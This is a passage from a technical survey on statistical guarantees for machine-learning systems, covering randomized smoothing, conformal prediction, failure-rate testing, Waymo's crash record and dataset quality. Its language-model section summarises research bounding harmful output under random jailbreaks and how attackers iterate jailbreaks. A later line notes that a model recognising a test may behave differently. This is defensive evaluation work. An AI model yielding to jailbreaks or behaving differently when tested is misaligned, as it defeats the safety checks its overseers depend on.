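Exact verification takes too long for many large networks. Statistical methods instead run the model many times and count the results. They don't need access to the weights, so they can work on a model of almost any size or design. But the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, and it depends on how the samples were drawn.

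Randomized smoothing gives guarantees about small changes to an input, and conformal prediction guarantees that a set of answers will include the right one, each with a stated probability. Researchers have recently applied similar statistical methods to language models.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) developed the version of randomized smoothing that most later research builds on. The method turns a classifier *f* into a "smoothed" classifier *g*. Given an image, *g* makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise shifts every pixel value by a separate random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

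To get a guarantee for one image, a developer would:

1. Run *f* on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, say "give way".
2. Run *f* on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit *p* on the label's true share of the vote, using a method that sets the limit too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If *p* is more than 1/2, conclude that *g* will still answer "give way" after any change to the image of Euclidean size less than *R* = σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise, give no guarantee.

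The Euclidean size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts that probability back to *z*, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and "give way" gets about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes, which is enough to set *p* at 0.9. The radius is then

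*R* = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

The radius of 0.64 assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On the more familiar scale from 0 to 255, a change of that size could shift one value by 163, a hundred values by 16 each, or a thousand values by 5 each. A typical test image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values. Spread evenly over all of them, the change would be less than half a brightness level each, which nobody could see. Fog that lightened every value by a tenth of the full range would have a Euclidean size of about 39 on the 0-to-1 scale, some 60 times the radius. Smoothing therefore does little to close the specification gap that also limits exact proofs.

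The formula works because changing the image by some amount moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when the change is small compared with σ, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose votes fastest, and found that it is one with a flat boundary between "give way" and everything else, at right angles to the change. If δ is the change and ‖δ‖ its size, such a classifier would still give the label a share of

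Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the original image. A change of 0.64 would put the altered image on the boundary and split the vote evenly, and any smaller change leaves "give way" with a majority. No classifier with the same vote share can do worse, so the result holds for all of them. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can infer a larger radius from the vote share alone.

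The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately. If a developer calculated guarantees for 50,000 images, up to 50 of those guarantees could be wrong on average. The guarantees also apply only to the smoothed classifier *g*, so a developer who tests *g* and then ships the ordinary classifier *f* has no guarantee for the shipped classifier.

Small departures from the procedure can also invalidate the guarantee. For example, a developer might discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count only the rest. If this filter discards nine copies out of ten and "give way" wins 90% of the remaining votes, using *p* = 0.9 would again give a radius of 0.64. But only 9% of all the noisy copies passed the filter and received that label, and the proof applies to that 9%. If the remaining copies that passed, 1% of the total, all went to one rival label, the proof would support a radius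 of only about 0.25. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examined a confidence filter that other researchers had released and found images whose label changed inside the miscalculated radius. They show that the filter can stay in place as long as the calculation counts the discarded copies.

### Results on ImageNet

Researchers usually report smoothing results on ImageNet, a large set of images sorted into 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose label is correct and provably stable within a given radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 19% at a radius of 2.0. At the time, no other method with guarantees had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

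A classifier trained on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs with added noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. They downloaded both models already trained. The denoiser was a diffusion model, a type of network mostly used to generate images. Later work, including *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), went back to training, but on pictures that had already gone through the denoiser. In the table, the figures in brackets are the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

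| Work | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 1,000 |
| *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* | 71.9% (81.1%) | 60.1% (77.0%) | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 100 |

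The last row has the highest figures, but with only 100 images the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Results also depend heavily on the classifier. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier and got 61.0% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%. Smoothing still certifies far more than methods that involve no sampling. One of these, *LipNeXt* (2026), builds the limit on sensitivity into the network and certified 22.4% at radius 1.0.

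### What smoothing costs

Adding noise lowers accuracy. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used correctly classified 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and their best smoothed version 82.8%. More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that no single noise level works well for both small and large radii. Its method uses a second model to set the noise level for each image, which adds about 60% to the computation.

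That computation already takes a long time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image on the hardware of the time. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on smoothing with less computation, reports that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on a newer processor, and one took 52 minutes for a single image. Their own model, which removes the noise and classifies in one step, took 6 seconds. It did slightly worse than the 52-minute method at radius 0.5 (62.6% against 64.6%) and better at radius 1.0 (45.2% against 38.4%).

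Even six seconds is too long for a car approaching a junction. A car could use fewer votes, since finding the majority label takes far fewer than calculating a radius. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier answered in 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could also cause abstentions by altering an image until two labels nearly tie. Without the full calculation, the developer would have no radius for the sign actually in front of the car and would know only how often similar images had passed in the laboratory.

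### Why the measure of change matters

Smoothing gives weak guarantees against changes limited per pixel, which is the kind of limit most exact proofs about images use. A change of ε to every pixel value has a Euclidean size of ε√*d*, where *d* is the number of values. For an ImageNet picture, √*d* is about 388, so the radius of 0.64 covers all changes of up to 0.64/388 ≈ 0.0017 per value, or about 0.4 of a brightness level.

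The exact methods in the previous section dealt with changes of up to 8 levels on much smaller images. Covering 8 levels on an ImageNet picture with the same 90% vote share would require a σ of about 9.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is enough noise to obscure the picture completely.

A different kind of noise wouldn't solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied the family of measures

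‖δ‖_q = (|δ₁|^q + … + |δ_d|^q)^(1/q).

Setting *q* = 2 in the ℓ_*q* norm gives the Euclidean size of a change to an image, and as *q* grows the norm approaches the largest change to any single pixel value. For *q* above 2, with the noise level and vote share fixed, the largest radius that can be guaranteed provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*q*), where *d* is the number of pixel values, and this becomes 1/√*d* when size is measured by the largest single change. The result covers any smooth, symmetric noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value, and Gaussian noise achieves the bound's rate.

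The barrier is less severe than it looks for two reasons. First, Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise, so σ can grow with resolution. Second, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues applies only to what can be proved from the votes alone. A network may be far more stable than its vote share can show, and a tool that examines the weights may be able to prove this if the network is small enough.

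### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction addresses correctness, which smoothing does not guarantee. It outputs a set of labels, such as {30 mph, 50 mph}, that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

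The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled examples that the developer did not use for training, such as 999 photographs of road signs. The developer calculates a score for each example, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model assigned the true label a low probability. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With *n* examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 999 photographs and a 90% target, this position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score.

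Suppose the 900th score is 0.7. For each new image, the system outputs every label whose score is at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model assigns 50% to "30 mph", 35% to "50 mph" and 15% to all other labels combined, the output contains both speed limits, and a car programmed to be cautious would follow the lower one.

Let *X* be the new image, *Y* its true label and *C*(*X*) the set. The coverage theorem, as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives it, is

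1 − α ≤ P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

In the example, the probability lies between 90% and 90.1%, though the upper limit is guaranteed only if no two scores tie. The theorem assumes exchangeability, which means that the 999 old examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among all the scores, and the set contains the true label whenever that score ranks in the first 900.

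Even a poor model reaches 90%, but its prediction sets are too large to be useful, so a certifier should check the size of the sets as well as how often they contain the right answer. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. For any particular sample of 999, the long-run rate will usually be between 88% and 92%.

### Averages and subgroups

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee averages over all images. Imagine that nine-tenths of a car's images come from daytime driving and one-tenth from the night. If the sets contain the true label for 98% of the daytime images but only 18% of the night-time ones, the overall rate is

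0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%.

The developer has met the target with a system that is useless after dark.

Calibrating separately for day and night fixes this if the developer has enough examples of each. But someone has to think of the groups in advance, and there are many others, such as wet nights, faded signs, and wet nights with faded signs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact 90% guarantee for every individual image is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states that when the inputs vary continuously, any method that achieved this for all data would have to output trivial sets, such as a list of every possible label.

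The same limitation appears when researchers use conformal methods to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replaced most of the noisy runs with a quick check and used a calibration sample to set its strictness. On ImageNet, at the small radius of 0.14, this cut the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51. The check approved 56% of images, while full smoothing approved 70%. On average, up to 5% of future images may pass the check even though an attacker has changed their label. The researchers state that this limit doesn't apply to any particular image, class or subgroup. The same unusual sign could therefore be in the 5% every time a commuter passes it.

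### Language models

A language model writes free text, so there is no short list of labels from which to build a set. One adaptation, conformal factuality, splits an answer into separate factual claims, scores each claim on how likely it is to be wrong, and deletes those that score above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using a calibration sample of prompts for which they have already checked the claims. With a 90% target, everything left in the answer should be correct for at least 90% of prompts like those in the sample.

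A guarantee that an answer contains no false claims, with a stated probability, is attractive for a medical or legal assistant. But an empty answer also contains no false claims, so the guarantee is of little use without a figure for how much useful text remains. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if it scores highly enough on a test of whether a reference text supports it. Another language model may carry out that test, and its mistakes then affect the guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that the standard method applies one threshold to all prompts. Good results on easy questions can therefore make up for bad ones on hard questions.

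*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) puts limits on the probability that a model responds to a given prompt with harmful text. Language models choose each word partly at random, so a prompt that has produced a thousand harmless answers can still produce a harmful one. Repeated sampling gives a confidence interval for the probability of harm, of the same kind that smoothing uses for vote shares. If that probability is tiny, the samples may contain no harmful answer, and the lower end of the interval is then zero.

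Nazeri and colleagues therefore search the tree of possible continuations, starting with the branches that the model's internal activity suggests are most likely to turn harmful. The model assigns a probability to each branch, so the harmful branches they find set a minimum for the total probability of harmful output. They obtained minimums above zero for leading models. Such a result is good evidence of a problem, but a search that finds no harmful branch doesn't rule one out.

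*Lumos* (2025) presents a framework for certifying language-model systems across variations on a prompt. For each of ten prompts, the experiment drew 50 random jailbreaks (text designed to make a model ignore its safety training) and calculated lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe response. The median lower limit was 0.57 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.77 for Qwen3-4B, both small models, but results differed greatly between prompts. For three of the ten, Qwen's upper limit was 0.21, so at least 79% of its responses to those jailbreaks were unsafe. For most of the others, the upper limit was 1, so the experiment did not establish whether the model was slightly unsafe or perfectly safe.

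*BEAVER* (2025) covers a whole distribution of prompts. Its verifier calculates deterministic bounds on the risk of each sampled prompt, and classes the prompt as risky if the bounds show that the risk exceeds a set threshold. Only the generalisation from the sampled prompts to the rest is statistical. One test used a distribution of adversarial contexts for requests that threaten privacy. For each of five models, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of those contexts were risky. The true figure could be higher, because the calculation counts undecided prompts as not risky.

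These results all describe a random draw from a list or procedure that the researchers wrote, but attackers don't draw at random. Someone who wants a harmful answer will try one jailbreak after another, keep the one that works and share it. If 1% of the jailbreaks in a distribution succeed, a person who makes 300 independent draws has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Smoothing avoids this weakness within its radius, because its guarantee there covers the worst change an attacker could choose.

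### Who chooses the distribution

Each of these guarantees depends on a source of randomness that somebody has to justify. This is easiest for smoothing, because the system generates the noise itself and an engineer can check that it uses the right σ. The theorem holds even if the noise doesn't resemble rain or dirt. But somebody still has to justify the claim that changes of a certain Euclidean size are the ones that matter, which is more plausible for a digital attack than for fog.

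Conformal prediction relies on randomness in the data. The 999 photographs must relate to tomorrow's photographs as if somebody had shuffled them all together. If the developer took all 999 from the video of a single afternoon's drive, neighbouring frames would show the same sign in the same light, and the sample might contain only 40 different signs and one kind of weather. The developer could still calculate a 900th score and report a figure of 90%, but the theorem would not apply to a drive in another town in January. Drawing the photographs at random from many journeys, over a whole year and the whole region, would come much closer to meeting the theorem's assumption. The match can still fail later if the roads or the camera change, so the developer needs some way to notice.

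A representative sample of prompts is even harder to get, because a new chatbot has no past users to sample from and an existing chatbot's users change their habits, partly in response to its safeguards. A certifier could reasonably accept a limit on the risk from a published set of jailbreaks, as long as the certificate names the set and its date.

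## Failure rates estimated from testing and operation

Regulators who approve a whole car will want to know how often it fails per mile or hour, whatever the cause. The direct way to find out is to run the system and count the failures. This requires somebody who can recognise a failure, but no access to the weights or formal specification. It works well when failures are fairly common. But the failures people most want to avoid are rare, and a system can run for years without one and still be too dangerous to approve.

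### The rule of three

Suppose a sign classifier labels *n* photographs without a mistake, and let *p* be its unknown probability of failing on each one. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, find the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* test photographs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand photographs without a mistake therefore support a claim of at most 3 mistakes per thousand. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one mistake and about 6.3/*n* with two. The 95% means that a classifier with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of making so few mistakes. It does not mean that this classifier has a 95% chance of having a failure rate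 below the bound, which would also depend on what people knew about it before the test.

The rule applies to hours of operation as well as to photographs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting the claim that a system meets this requirement would take about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, of failure-free operation. With a thousand copies running in parallel, it would still take 342 years. The requirement isn't excessive, because even if one system on an airliner meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

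The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that test conditions match those of use, and each assumption is easy to violate. If a thousand video frames show only 40 different signs, and the classifier gets either every frame of a sign right or every frame wrong, then the effective *n* is 40 and the bound is about 7% instead of 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies what an assessor can still claim when one failure changes the chance of another. Retraining produces a different classifier, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence must come from the same version of the software as the claim. Tests in sunshine don't support claims about performance in snow, and a language model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently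 in use.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Nobody can run a test for 342,000 years, so engineers have looked for shortcuts. Littlewood and Strigini examined several, as did Butler and Finelli (1993) in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both pairs concluded that none comes close to the required levels of reliability.

One shortcut is to extrapolate from debugging. Engineers fix each bug as it appears, track the falling failure rate, and predict the rate after the last fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 fixes. But by then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs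 a second, so the method doesn't make testing any shorter in practice.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Testing finds the bugs that cause the most frequent failures early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

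Another shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. The runway-sign system with two networks has this weakness, since a sign half hidden in fog is hard for both.

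Ordinary testing can miss this kind of dependence. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true figure might be once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for a century without seeing a joint failure and conclude that the versions were independent, even though the system was a thousand times less reliable than they thought.

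Littlewood and Strigini also considered the record of the development process. If a company has used the same method on *n* earlier products, all of them met their targets, and nobody had any prior view of the method, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of missing the target. They also found that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. Combining the two kinds of evidence helps, but by far less than the several orders of magnitude needed.

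Software can still be very reliable. Before a large outage in January 1990, telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Engineers could tell because many copies had been in use, but such evidence is not available before release.

The argument is also weaker for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could reach their target in 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A sign classifier can likewise process stored photographs much faster than a car passes signs. The slow part is collecting enough independent, correctly labelled photographs representative of the roads where the car will drive.

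### How many miles would a self-driving car need?

In *Driving to Safety*, a widely cited report for the American research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take 12.5 years.

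That is the easiest case because it assumes a perfect record. The table gives the miles needed for more demanding claims and for more common events, all at 95% confidence. The mileage in the last row is also enough to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
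|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test with no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The imagined fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish a low death rate by test-driving cars before selling them. They also warned that their figures were optimistic, because they treated the human rate as exactly known and fixed. But people don't report all crashes, and the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles since 1994.

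### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car, but developers have design reviews, simulations and verification results before a car reaches a public road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed a method called conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge without overstating it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

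Bayesian inference normally starts with a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when a test produces no failures the invented details can drive the answer. The conservative method asks for much less:

- an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than the human one;
- a probability θ that the car already meets this goal;
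- a floor below which the rate cannot go, because a tyre or engine may fail even if the software is perfect.

Evidence for θ can come from the track record of similar systems, from simulation, and from verification of the car's safety subsystems. Verification matters most for a learned driving system, because engineers can check a simple safety monitor by conventional methods even when they can't prove the learned part correct.

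Infinitely many prior distributions fit these three statements. The method picks the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the true rate is below a required bound *p*. When the test has no failures, that worst case is easy to describe. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above *p*, because a car that only barely misses the requirement is the hardest kind of bad car to expose by driving. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence is at least

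*C* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Solving for *n* gives, very nearly,

*n* = ln[ *C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ) ] / (*p* − ε).

In the published example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident. If θ is 90%, the expression inside the logarithm is 19/9 ≈ 2.11, its logarithm is 0.747, and *n* is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If θ is 10%, *n* rises to 476 million miles.

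The mileage required by the same formula depends heavily on the prior confidence θ. At θ = 50% it is 273 million miles, almost the same as the RAND figure. At θ = 95% it is zero, because the assessor is already as confident as the claim requires. In the published example, 69 million miles of driving only reduces the doubt from 10% to 5%.

By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past projects, justifying 90% confidence would take eight earlier cars that had all met the goal. Confirming by driving alone that even one of them had met it would take about 27 billion miles without a death. A well-verified safety monitor is a better argument, though someone would have to show that it detects the dangers the learned driver misses. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's developers similarly conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence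 after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

A single death changes the calculation greatly. For a stricter bound of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, with θ still at 90%, Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles if one death occurs, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a flat prior. The worst case now assumes that a car which meets the goal is as safe as the floor allows, at one death in a quadrillion miles. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. This assumption is too cautious, and an assessor who could justify a higher floor would require fewer miles.

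The method is also easy to misuse. A prior that is the worst case for one measure, such as confidence in a bound, can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a deliberately cautious reading of a safety monitor's log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions if the log counts the monitor's failures without recording whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger.

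### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the cars drove about 50 million miles in three months. That is more than twice what the fleet imagined by Kalra and Paddock at RAND would cover in a year.

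The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The reductions vary a good deal by crash type.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
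|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals in charts, but the crash counts are enough to calculate approximate ones. About 183 injury crashes occurred against 1,024 expected, a reduction of between 79% and 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the counts were 3 against 58 expected, and with so few events the interval is wider, from 85% to 99%. These intervals account only for chance and not for errors in the human benchmark, which could easily be larger.

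### Who did the analysis, and against which drivers?

Waymo's own researchers produced these figures and wrote the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The newer company figures use the same methods on nearly five times as many miles.

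The best outside check is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its researchers read the crash reports themselves and counted the crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the injury-crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

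The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, also helps to explain the weakest result in the table. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, as a car has limited control over the driver behind it.

The IIHS results varied more across cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but for injury crashes and over a longer period. The size of the benefit seems to depend on which crashes are counted. In June 2025 Waymo (2025) changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes, though people can still download data on minor ones. This focus is defensible because injuries matter more than dents, but Waymo chose it for reporting on its own vehicles.

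The outside researchers also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this by comparing only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It finds the same pattern of relatively few intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this comparison can't show whether crashes are rarer overall.

The human benchmark depends on several judgements. Waymo uses police records from the areas where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that people fail to report 32% of them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it reflects present traffic, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A study of insurance claims by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses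 this by also comparing Waymo with recent models driven by humans. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits of the IIHS comparison. The comparison excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people aboard to hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, empty seats probably explain little of the difference. Waymo's own figures also exclude freeways, and they don't measure performance in snow, which its current cities rarely get.

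Waymo's software changes pose a harder problem, because the company changed its software many times over these miles and counts all the versions together. The record therefore describes an average across versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. Waymo argues that researchers commonly group different products when they study a technology such as automatic braking, and that separate figures for each version would include too few crashes to analyse. Combining versions is fair when judging whether Waymo's cars have made the roads safer so far, but a certifier asked to approve next month's version needs some reason to believe that it is no worse. In the conservative Bayesian example, after 69 million miles without a death in the old version, the new one must drive another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, or 170 million if the assessor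 is 80% sure.

### Deaths

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. By the rule of three, it would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no worse than the 2013 national average. Driving 271 million miles without a death would fall just short, although human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 rate. The national rate is also a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads.

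How soon Waymo can show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers depends on how much lower the rate is. If it is 20% lower, Waymo needs the 11 billion miles RAND calculated, which would take more than 50 years at its pace in the second quarter of 2026. If it is 80% lower, a Poisson calculation with the same confidence and chance of success gives about 580 million miles, which Waymo could reach in about a year and a half.

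The evidence on deaths is indirect. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, and fatal crashes have much in common with those that cause serious injuries. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator and cover only crashes that humans had, so they can't show whether the software would make fatal mistakes that a human wouldn't.

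## Measuring and certifying the quality of training datasets

Crash records take years to accumulate, so a developer who wants approval before release has to rely heavily on datasets. The training set determines what a model learns, and the test set determines its score. Both are easier to inspect than the model's weights, because people can look at a photograph and its label.

In their survey, Ashmore and colleagues say a dataset should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They treat relevance as part of validation, because it concerns how well the data suit the actual use, and the other three properties as part of verification. An assessor can check some of this by counting, but the survey lists 11 open challenges for much of the rest.

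| Property | What an assessor can examine | What the survey left open |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Where the data came from, and features that predict the answer suspiciously well | Detecting backdoors; showing that synthetic data match real use; detecting and correcting leaks of information |
| Complete | How densely samples cover each region, and which regions are empty | Measuring coverage of real conditions; sampling the effects of faults; measuring coverage of attacks |
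| Balanced | The number of samples for each class and feature | Finding small, isolated groups; understanding the effect of an imbalance; correcting it |
| Accurate | Sensor errors, disagreements between labellers, and bugs in recording software | Keeping many labellers consistent; checking a complex simulation |

Some of these challenges now have partial solutions. For example, software can flag labels that are probably wrong, so people need to check only those. Others will probably never be fully solved, because nobody can list everything that might happen on British roads or every attack that someone might invent.

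### Relevance, balance and accuracy

The relevance of data depends first on their source. If some images come from a simulator, the developer needs evidence that simulated signs resemble real ones, which was a weak point of the runway-sign classifier. The developer must also check for data leakage, in which the training data contain information that the system won't have in use. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of patient numbers in a medical dataset. If patients with an existing diagnosis have distinctive numbers, a model can learn to recognise the numbers instead of the disease, and will then do well in tests but badly on new patients.

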